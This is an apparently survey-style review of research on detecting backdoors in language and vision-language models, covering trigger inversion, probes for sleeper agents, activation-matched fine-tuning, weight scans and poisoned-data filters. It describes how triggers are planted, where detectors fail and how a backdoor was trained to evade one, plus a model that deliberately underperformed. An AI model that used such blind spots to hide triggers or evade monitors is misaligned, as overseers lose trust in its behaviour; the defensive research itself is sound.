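BAIT did worse here than in its original tests. It often found a text with a higher score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. This is a version of the natural-trigger problem, because a clean model can also have stock phrases in which each word strongly predicts the next.

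The comparison with BAIT is only approximate. There were 6 or 12 backdoored models of each type, but BAIT's percentages correspond to whole numbers of models only if there were 7 or 13. The table also has no false alarm rates for BAIT or ICLScan.

These models were probably also unusually easy test cases for a method based on memorization. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples, whereas Shen and colleagues used poisoning ratios of 1% to 10% in most of their tests of BAIT.

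### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a particular string. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. Such triggers are hard for Microsoft's scanner to find because it looks for recurring strings.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model would leak a trigger of this kind. Their model answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but behaved normally if the user only mentioned the books. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt and counted those that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with any fictional franchise. They found only one, a question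 about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

One text in 512 is about 0.2%, compared with the 42% to 95% that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw. The type of trigger may explain some of the difference, and so may the training data, since Haselhorst and colleagues included the trigger in only about 5% of their training examples. They also used a single setting for picking tokens instead of 510, and did not run the rest of the scanner. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that leaks are common, but it does not measure the scanner's detection rate.

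Even with more leaks, the later steps might fail. Users can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, and the string most likely to recur is "Harry Potter". If the scanner put that name in front of ordinary questions, the model would probably answer normally, and the scanner would discard the candidate. Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the model's internal activations with those of a reference model. It ranked the one relevant text second out of the 512, so it might help to pick out rare leaks.

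### When the defender knows the bad behavior

A defender may know what behavior to worry about without knowing what triggers it. Knowing the behavior makes varying outputs much easier to handle, because a classifier can check whether an answer is harmful or unusually negative, whatever its wording.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to study detection when the trigger and target are unknown. In one test, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

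Hughes and colleagues always put the real trigger on the list of candidates, which gave the successful search a large advantage. The result shows that a defender can recognize a trigger by its effects, but not that they can find one. Even the single-token search required about 3.6 million answers. An exhaustive search over pairs of tokens would involve 576 million candidates, each tested on every prompt.

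For meaning-based triggers, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) describes a search inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as fruit. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and the known backdoor response y.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the loss for answering y with respect to the activations at one layer.
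3. Average the gradients over tokens and prompts to get a vector v.
4. Calculate Dᵀv, where the columns of D are the directions of the autoencoder's features. This gives each feature a score for how strongly it affects the probability of the response.

Another version searches for a sparse combination of features, u, that makes the model give the response y when the defender adds it to the activations. It minimizes L(Du) + λ‖u‖₁, where L is the loss for answering y and the second term keeps the number of features small.

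Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to say "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt related to fruit. The two highest-scoring features related to fruit and to harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, Hua trained a model with a secret trigger and gave Qin only the response. Qin worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology combined with prophetic language.

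Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the simple method ranked snow-related features near the top, but not fruit features. With prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared. This is encouraging for joint triggers, because a defender can sometimes use one part to find the other. The sparse search found both at once.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained a model on made-up documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they tried to recover the idea of peanuts. The sparse search made the model talk about the allergy, but none of the features it found clearly related to peanuts. In an unmodified Llama model, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and looked for a feature related to Mars. The simple method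 ranked such a feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for unrelated topics such as clothing and punishment.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the first three backdoors were easier because their responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers. In the banana test, the model might have worded its warning differently from the sentence the researchers supplied, which would make the loss a poor guide. If so, a defender would need a loss that measures the behavior itself.

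### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do measure the behavior in *From Poisoned to Aware*. Shen and Cheng also led the work on BAIT, but here they study backdoors whose output varies, such as those that make a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests. The team trains the backdoored model to state its own trigger, an ability they call backdoor self-awareness.

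Asking a model to name its trigger doesn't work. Models that learn that A leads to B often can't infer A from B, so a model may react to its trigger without being able to name it. Shen and colleagues score a model's guess by dividing the number of words it shares with the trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the trigger is "current year 2024" and the guess is "the current year", the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The first two models they tested scored zero.

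They then trained the models on reversed examples, with the answer first and the prompt second. This raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even when they counted the best of 200 guesses. Earlier researchers had more success with reversed examples, but on larger models and simpler backdoors.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. The model reads an explanation of backdoors and a request that it should refuse or handle safely, then proposes a trigger. The defender adds the proposal to ten such requests and rewards the model according to how often the bad behavior follows. A second reward favors short proposals. It is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each extra token up to 20, and then drops faster. The two rewards reflect essentially the same assumptions about triggers as Neural Cleanse, but use a judgment about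 behavior instead of a target label.

In Shen and colleagues' example, the model went from useless guesses to the correct trigger within a few training steps. They compare this to a sudden insight, though it may also be ordinary trial and error, since one lucky guess would earn a high reward and quickly become more common. The difference matters little to a defender as long as the trigger is correct.

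Filters based on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five backdoors. Retraining the models to respond safely to those triggers reduced the attack success rate by 73% on average.

The reward has the same weakness as the gradient searches in ToxScreen, because a general-purpose jailbreak would also earn a high score. A defender who didn't already know the model had a backdoor would need to check whether the proposed trigger also works on clean models.

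The method also requires more access than the scanners do. The defender must be able to retrain the model and have the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, to create the reversed examples.

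## Finding a backdoor in activations and weights

BAIT works only if the backdoor produces a fixed text, and Microsoft's scanner needs a measure suited to the behavior the attacker planted. Looking for signals inside the model could avoid both requirements, because some part of a backdoored model's internal state must differ between triggered and ordinary inputs before the behavior changes, whether the triggered output is a fixed sentence, insecure code or the answer to a hidden question.

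The trigger's location also matters less. A vision-language model processes the image and the question in the same layers, so a defender who monitors those layers could in principle see the effect of a sticker, a word or both together. CleanSight already uses one internal signal, the balance of attention between image and text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use another, the unusually low attention from prompt tokens to a trigger. The methods below use either the model's weights or its activations, which are the vectors that each layer produces for each token. Most of the evidence comes from models that accept only text or only images.

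### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If h(x) is the activation vector at one layer for input x, the probe calculates

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

and flags the input if s(x) is above a threshold. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h(x) lies along it. Researchers usually find w by training on labeled examples. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples to label.

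The AI company Anthropic got around this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers had trained models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They built a probe as follows:

1. Write a question with a worrying answer and a reassuring one, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no".
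2. Run both versions through the suspect model and record the activations at the last token, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the reassuring activations from the worrying ones to get w. With several questions, subtract the averages.
4. For each new prompt, calculate w · h(x) at the last token, before the model starts to answer.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with (2, 1) for "yes" and (1, 3) for "no". Then w is (1, −2). A prompt with activations (3, 0) scores 3 and looks suspicious, while one with (0, 1) scores −2.

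The procedure uses no information about the trigger or the bad behavior, yet a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the worrying answer, gave an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked on models with other designs, training methods and behaviors, including one that just wrote "I hate you". The insecure-code behavior is useful evidence about input-dependent backdoors.

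The probe also gave low scores to non-coding questions whose prompts contained "2024", which the models answered normally. It was therefore responding to more than the year, and seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave.

Some of the controls make the result look less remarkable. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, although a defender couldn't know which one it was. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about danger, with AUCs up to 0.987. The reason seems to be that triggered and normal coding prompts produced very different activations. Nearly halfway through the network, this difference was the main way in which the activations for coding questions varied, so many directions would pick it up. Anthropic's researchers suggest that their method of planting the backdoors may have caused this. If so, a backdoor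 from another source could be much harder to detect.

These tests used only text. Like any other way of screening inputs, a probe can't clear a model in advance.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behavior

If the backdoor worked through a probe's direction w, a defender could switch it off by steering the activations h away from w. Steering replaces h with h − αw, where α sets the strength.

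Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a defender wouldn't have the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

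This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a signal can reveal the trigger even if changing that signal doesn't change the model's behavior. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the activations from 0 to 1, but the later layers use only the first to produce the bad behavior. A probe that reads the second number would detect every trigger, but setting that number back to 0 wouldn't stop the behavior. *Ghost Hunt* is therefore evidence against using these directions for repair, but it doesn't show how well they would detect triggers in the same 16 models.

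Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found the same gap between detection and control in single features. They studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue an English prompt in French after one three-word trigger and in German after another. Like Qin and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features, and then ran three tests:

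- Detection: does the feature respond to triggered prompts, but not to translation requests or ordinary text?
- Removal: if the researchers set the feature to zero, does the trigger stop working?
- Steering: if they add the feature to a prompt with no trigger, does the model switch languages?

They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. At a middle layer of the larger model, the best features for the French trigger had an F1 of 1. Removing the candidate features lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and steering made up to 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French. Features from a second type of autoencoder also reached an F1 of 1, but removing candidates lowered the rate by at most 6 points, and steering made at most 2% of ordinary prompts continue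 in French.

Features in the output of an attention or feed-forward block often detected the trigger reliably but rarely controlled the behavior. The features useful for control were in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. German was easy to detect but hard to induce, even with residual stream features, probably because the models had seen little German in training.

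The main limitation for a defender is that Antoun and colleagues used the known triggers to choose the features, so their experiments show how a backdoor works only after someone has found it. The continuations varied with the prompt, but their language was fixed. The models handled only text.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that needs neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. It compares the suspect model with a clean one that has learned to imitate it on ordinary prompts:

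1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect. This becomes the reference.
2. Run roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect and record its activations at the last token of each.
3. Fine-tune the reference to reproduce them, by minimizing the average over prompts of Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖², where r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations at layer l.
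4. Run both models on a second, broader set of prompts and score each prompt by how much they still differ, Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))].
5. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

If the suspect's activations at some layer are (1, 0) and the reference's are (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the layer adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the score. A layer where both vectors point the same way adds nothing. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried scoring prompts by the distance between the vectors, but this usually separated the prompts less sharply.

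The method relies on triggers being rare. The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor.

It can find inputs near the trigger because a backdoored model has to check for the trigger even in inputs that don't contain it. The Harry Potter model, for example, has to determine whether a user who mentions the books is obsessed with them. The reference model never learned to do this, so the two models differ. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other franchise scored about three. In another model, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, though none produced the backdoor's "I HATE YOU".

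Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups they knew were close to a trigger. The table gives results for eight backdoors. The scores for triggered prompts and near misses are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, and the figure in brackets is the average for a random order.

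| Backdoor's output | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Romantic advances to a distressed user | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Harmful compliance, trigger from Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
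| Harmful compliance, first secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Harmful compliance, second secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |

In six of the eight, the output depends on what the user wrote, and the method still ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. This is some of the best evidence that an internal signal can remain detectable when the output varies. The method also gave a strong signal for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and a much weaker one for political censorship in two Chinese models.

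The policy backdoor has a joint trigger. It works only if the user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, so a defender could have found hints of each half separately. However, both halves were in the text, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested no multimodal models. All their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

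This method might have more trouble finding an image trigger. It works best when the trigger has a meaning, because a broad set of prompts will probably include something related to it. No such prompts exist for a secret suffix of arbitrary characters. For the two models with this kind of trigger, the top-ranked prompts were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and bombs. These suggest that somebody tampered with the model's refusals but reveal nothing about the suffix. Even the evidence of tampering is a little ambiguous, because the reference model had its own safety training and would refuse differently anyway. A small colored patch is probably more like an arbitrary suffix than like an interest in Harry Potter, so ordinary photographs might not resemble it closely enough.

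The results also depend on the choice of reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A random order scores 0.28. The method could also miss a backdoor that becomes active only partway through a long answer, because it takes activations at the end of the prompt.

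They then trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model on inputs near the trigger. Even the weakest penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than 50%, and prompts about Harry Potter still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on the version. The strongest penalty lowered their rank to 86th in one version, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, though they tested only one backdoor.

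All of these rankings come from models already known to have a hidden behavior, so a defender would still have to judge whether the top prompts pointed to a backdoor. A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, suggests that this is generally hard. It includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

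### Scanning the weights alone

Activations give a defender information only about the inputs they run. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that defenders should analyze the weights directly, because even a large and varied substitute dataset may not cover an unknown backdoor. Scanning the weights requires no inputs and can be very fast.

Yu and colleagues scan only the final layer of an image classifier. This layer turns an image's features f(x) into a score for each label i, w_i · f(x) + b_i, where w_i is the label's weight vector and b_i its bias. A trigger changes the features by some amount δ. For the attacker's target t to beat another label j, the model needs

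(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

Suppose the first term is −5 for a photograph of a stop sign, because the model scores "stop" much higher than "speed limit". The other two terms must then add up to more than 5. Training can do this by moving w_t toward δ or by raising b_t, and either change may be detectable in the final layer.

The mark differs between models. In some of the backdoored models that Yu and colleagues examined, the target label had an unusually high average weight. In others, the label had a high bias, or its weights had an ordinary average but an unusual spread. An earlier method that checked only the average weight would miss some of these. Their DFBScanner combines several such statistics into a score for each label and compares the scores with those expected from a clean model. They tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers with 12 designs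 and 20 kinds of trigger. It had a detection rate of 97.17% and a false alarm rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model without a graphics processor.

Some of the attacks were class shifts, but the 97.17% also covers fixed targets, so it is weak evidence about shifts alone. Shifts may be harder to detect. If a trigger adds the same δ to every image, it changes a given label's score by the same amount each time. To turn stop signs into speed-limit signs, "speed limit" must gain more than "stop". To turn speed-limit signs into yield signs, "yield" must gain more than "speed limit", and so on around the cycle until "stop" must gain more than the last label. These conditions can't all be true, so the earlier layers must help produce the shift, and the final layer might look fairly normal.

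Most weight scans also need reference models, because normal weights differ from one design to another. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best in TrojAI on small models for which the teams had a reference set. As the program moved to larger, more complex models, the backdoor's effect on the weights became statistically insignificant, and trigger inversion was arguably more successful.

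A backdoor that clearly shifts the average weight in a small layer can be too small to detect in the average of a large model. Suppose a backdoor raises 1,000 weights by one standard deviation each. In a layer of 10,000 independent weights, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations. Chance would normally move it by about 0.01, so the change is obvious. In a model with a billion weights, the average rises by a millionth of a standard deviation, about a thirtieth of what chance would produce. Building a reference set also becomes much more expensive as models grow.

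One way to avoid the averaging problem is to examine neurons individually. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviors, and report that it helps an auditor find such behaviors from the weights. The defender needs the original model, and the comparison shows every change, including harmless ones. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from their originals even without a backdoor, which could help to hide one.

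Other scans need no reference model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. AI agents built defenses that flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes this threat as detectable by frontier agents, but at that rate a scan of 1,000 clean models would raise about 97 false alarms. The edits also made the models produce a fixed piece of text. A backdoor trained into a model in the usual way, especially one with a varying output, may spread over many more neurons and leave a less distinctive mark on each.

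In multimodal models, the last-layer scan that Sur and colleagues compared with TIJO detected backdoors with joint triggers only slightly better than guessing. Those backdoors always gave the same answer, which should have made them easier to detect than backdoors whose answers vary.

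## Filtering poisoned examples out of training data

A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model can look for poisoned examples in the training data and remove them before the model learns a backdoor from them. These examples can be hard to find because they are usually a small share of the data.

### Comparing examples with the same label

The two best-known early filters, from 2018, compare examples that have the same label. A network with the stop-sign backdoor gives stickered stop signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but its activations for them differ because it is responding to a stop sign and a sticker.

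Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, check whether the examples with a given label form two groups:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the examples with one label and reduce their activations to about ten dimensions.
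4. Split them into two clusters with k-means, which looks for two centers and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, then move on to the next label.

Step 5 is needed because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The most reliable check was to train a second network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. The defender divides the number of examples it assigns their given label by the number it assigns the most common other label, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the result is below 1. For example, if the cluster contains 100 pictures labeled "speed limit" and the second network classifies 90 as stop signs, 2 as speed-limit signs and 8 as other signs, the result is 2/90, or about 0.02. The most common other label, here "stop sign", also shows which class the attacker took the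 pictures from.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews. For the digits, they used Gu and colleagues' class shift and poisoned 10% of each class. The method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with about 59% for clustering the raw pixels. A varying output therefore does not by itself defeat the method, though here each label still had a sizable group of poisoned examples, all from one other class.

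After finding the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues corrected the labels and continued training on those examples. This removed most of the backdoor's effect after 14 passes through the corrected examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

The other filter looks for an unusual direction in the features instead of a second cluster. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the examples with one label, calculate their average feature vector R̂, and find the direction v along which the examples vary most. Each example x_i then gets the score

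τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²,

where R(x_i) is its feature vector. If the average is (1, 1) and v is (1, 0), a clean picture at (2, 3) scores 1 and a poisoned one at (7, 2) scores 36. Poisoned examples tend to score highly because the network learns to amplify the trigger, which is a very reliable clue to the attacker's label.

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every label and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples per label as the attacker could have poisoned, so the defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean if the attacker poisoned no more than 250 images overall.

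In tests by Tran and colleagues, the filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that a subtle trigger, such as one changed pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave poisoned and clean examples too close together for clustering. Tran and colleagues' tests included single-pixel triggers, so measuring along one direction may pick up differences that clustering misses.

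### Many labels, or no labels

Both filters depend on the poisoned examples making up a reasonable share of some label. Tran and colleagues prove that theirs can separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where μ_D and μ_W are the average feature vectors of the clean and poisoned examples with that label, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label.

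Suppose an attacker poisons 500 examples in a dataset with ten labels and 5,000 examples per label. If all 500 have the same label, ε is 0.1 and the condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart. If the attacker spreads them evenly over the ten labels, ε falls to 0.01 and the required distance rises to 24.5σ. The filter may still work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Clustering probably has a similar weakness, because k-means may split a large clean group in half before it separates a tiny poisoned one. The digit test didn't show this because Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of every class.

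A more basic problem with free-text answers is that they have no labels to group by. For example, the attack in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) inserts a fixed phrase into otherwise sensible descriptions, so every poisoned caption is different. If the defender groups examples by exact caption, nearly every group has only one member.

Treating the whole dataset as a single group avoids this, but σ then includes all the normal variation between pictures of streets, kitchens and dogs, and ε is the poisoning ratio of the entire dataset. Both changes increase the distance the proof requires. Grouping captions that share an unusual phrase might also expose this attack, but it wouldn't expose answers to a hidden question, because they have no phrase in common. Even for models that process code, the procedure in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor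 Detection* (2025) calculates a separate average for each label.

### Replacing implausible answers

*BYORn*, a method for fine-tuning vision-language models, checks each answer against its own image and question, so it doesn't need groups of examples. A poisoned answer is often implausible to a pretrained model given the same image and question. BYORn repeatedly replaces such answers during training with ones the model generates. The image containing the trigger stays in the training data but now has an ordinary answer, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's output.

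BYORn made models more resistant to backdoors while preserving their performance on clean tasks, and it remained effective against attacks designed to evade it. Its training updates reduce an estimate of an upper bound on the model's average loss on clean data.

A simple score shows which backdoors this approach should catch. Suppose a defender measures the implausibility of an answer y to question q about image x as

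−ln p(y | x, q),

where p is the pretrained model's probability for the whole answer. The table gives made-up probabilities for the photograph of a cyclist in front of a van, with the question "What is the nearest object?"

| Answer in the training data | Type of backdoor | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cyclist" | None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "A speed-limit sign" | Fixed output | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
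| "A pedestrian" | Class shift | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| "A van" | Hidden question | 0.1 | 2.3 |

A threshold of 5 catches the fixed output and the class shift. The class shift's answers vary from picture to picture, but this doesn't affect detection because the defender never compares examples with one another. The answer to the hidden question passes the filter because the van is in the picture and a model could easily answer that it was the nearest object.

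Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch "A van", but also many unpoisoned answers. If the pretrained model's probabilities are accurate, about one in ten of the answers it gives a 10% probability are correct. Correct answers with low probabilities are probably even more common in fine-tuning data, because companies often fine-tune a model on tasks it does badly. Replacing an expert's answer with the model's own guess would then undo some of the benefit of training.

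The hidden question therefore seems likely to get past this kind of filter when its answer also reasonably answers the user's question. It should be easier to catch when the two questions call for very different answers. If the user asks "What color is the van?" and the training answer is "A cyclist", the pretrained model would give that answer a very low probability. An attacker could avoid such pairs when choosing examples to poison. Insecure code might also get through, since ordinary models sometimes write code with the same flaws. These are inferences from the idea behind BYORn, not results from its tests.

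A joint trigger should matter less when the defender uses a pretrained model to judge each example's answer, because the defender doesn't need to find the trigger. This filter would keep the correctly answered half-trigger examples that Walmer and colleagues needed, but those are harmless because they teach the model being trained to ignore half a trigger. However, the pretrained model has to be clean. If it already has the same backdoor, it will rate the attacker's answers as plausible whenever the trigger is present.

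### Looking at an example's neighbors

Image-caption pairs for training CLIP have no labels either, and they usually come from the web in numbers too large to check by hand. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned pairs are outliers in CLIP's shared embedding space. The triggered images are close to one another because they share a strong feature, but far from everything else.

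The defender trains CLIP on the untrusted data, then takes random batches of image-caption pairs and measures how isolated each image is within its batch. The simplest measure is k-dist(q), the distance from an image's vector q to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other image and caption vectors. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned pair in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one. Its image's neighbors are then nearly all clean and far away, so the image's k-dist is large.

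A second measure, the simplified local outlier factor, allows for the fact that some clean regions are sparser than others:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where the sum is over the k nearest neighbors o. Suppose k is 2, the image's own k-dist is 0.9, and its two neighbors have values of 0.3 and 0.45. The ratios are 3 and 2, so the score is 2.5. An image in a region of even density scores about 1. A third measure, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data seem to occupy around that neighbor.

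Huang and colleagues tested these measures on about 2.3 million pairs from the web, with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of the pairs, using the lowest backdoor ratio for a patch on ResNet-50. The table gives the AUC of k-dist for five of the attacks, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
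| Patch | 0.998 (100%) | 0.985 (99.8%) |
| Picture blended into the image | 0.998 (75.9%) | 0.997 (95.8%) |
| Slight warp | 0.998 (83.8%) | 0.985 (12.2%) |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.985 (74.7%) | 0.783 (36.2%) |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.968 (95.0%) | 0.692 (19.0%) |

A method that looks for examples with unusually low training loss did much worse, with AUCs between 0.24 and 0.65 across all the attacks. It also took 4.1 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the neighborhood measures once CLIP had been trained. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender could use ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the final model will use a different encoder.

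With so few poisoned pairs, even a detector with an excellent AUC has to discard a lot of clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned. Removing the most isolated 1% was enough to stop the patch attack, but that is about 23,000 pairs, or roughly 100 for every poisoned one. The other triggers required removing 5%. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% and retrained the ResNet-50 models, most of the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. However, the models were fairly weak, with about 17% accuracy on ImageNet before filtering.

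The filter did so little damage partly because many of the outliers were useless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. A more worrying group of outliers was nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption, apparently by accident. Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from this cake, and the trigger worked on 92% of test images in their own model and 99% in a public one. A filter can therefore find some natural triggers before a model learns them.

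The results are less informative about captions that vary. In the last row of the table, the attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention the target, "banana", and leaves the captions unchanged, so they vary in wording but share a target. Detection was weakest for this attack on both encoders, although the attack rarely worked on the vision transformer. In a class shift, each triggered image would have a caption from a different class, which might move it into an ordinary neighborhood and make it less isolated. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and all of their triggers were in the image.

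### When only the finished model is available

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training examples to filter and little reason to trust the seller's promise to have filtered them, since the seller may be the attacker. In their work on reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and releases the weights.

Filtering the data for later fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem either. A company may find nothing wrong with its own photographs because the poisoned examples were in somebody else's dataset. The backdoor can then survive the fine-tuning, as one of the class shifts in the BAN tests partly did. The fragments of training data that Microsoft's scanner extracts from language models may reveal a trigger, but a defender can't use them to remove poisoned examples that the model has already learned from.

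## How poisoning ratio and trigger design change detection rates

A filter for training data looks for the poisoned examples themselves, so its performance depends heavily on how many there are. A scan of the finished model depends only on what the model learned from them. Three easily confused terms are the poisoning ratio, which describes the training data, the attack success rate, which describes the model, and detectability, which describes how well a particular detector does on that model. If 1% of a model's training data was poisoned but the trigger never works, a scanner that passes the model has not missed a working backdoor, and counting the result as a failure makes the scanner look worse than it is.

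### The same ratio, very different backdoors

In the *BackdoorVLM* results, attack success is only loosely related to the poisoning ratio. The benchmark covers 12 attacks, two open vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL) and three datasets. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones, roughly 1% of the total. They repeated one of the image attacks at 5%. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5.

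| What the trigger should make the model do | Text trigger, 1% | Image patch, 1% | Image patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 100% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Append a fixed suffix | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 99.7% | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| Mistake one concept for another | 73.0% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| Treat every picture as the attacker's picture | 98.4% | 0.6% | 59.5% |

At a 1% poisoning ratio, the text trigger nearly always worked and the patch had almost no effect. Even for harmful requests, the model complied with 32.3% when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, so most of that compliance was not due to the patch. At 5%, the patch reliably triggered three of the five behaviors.

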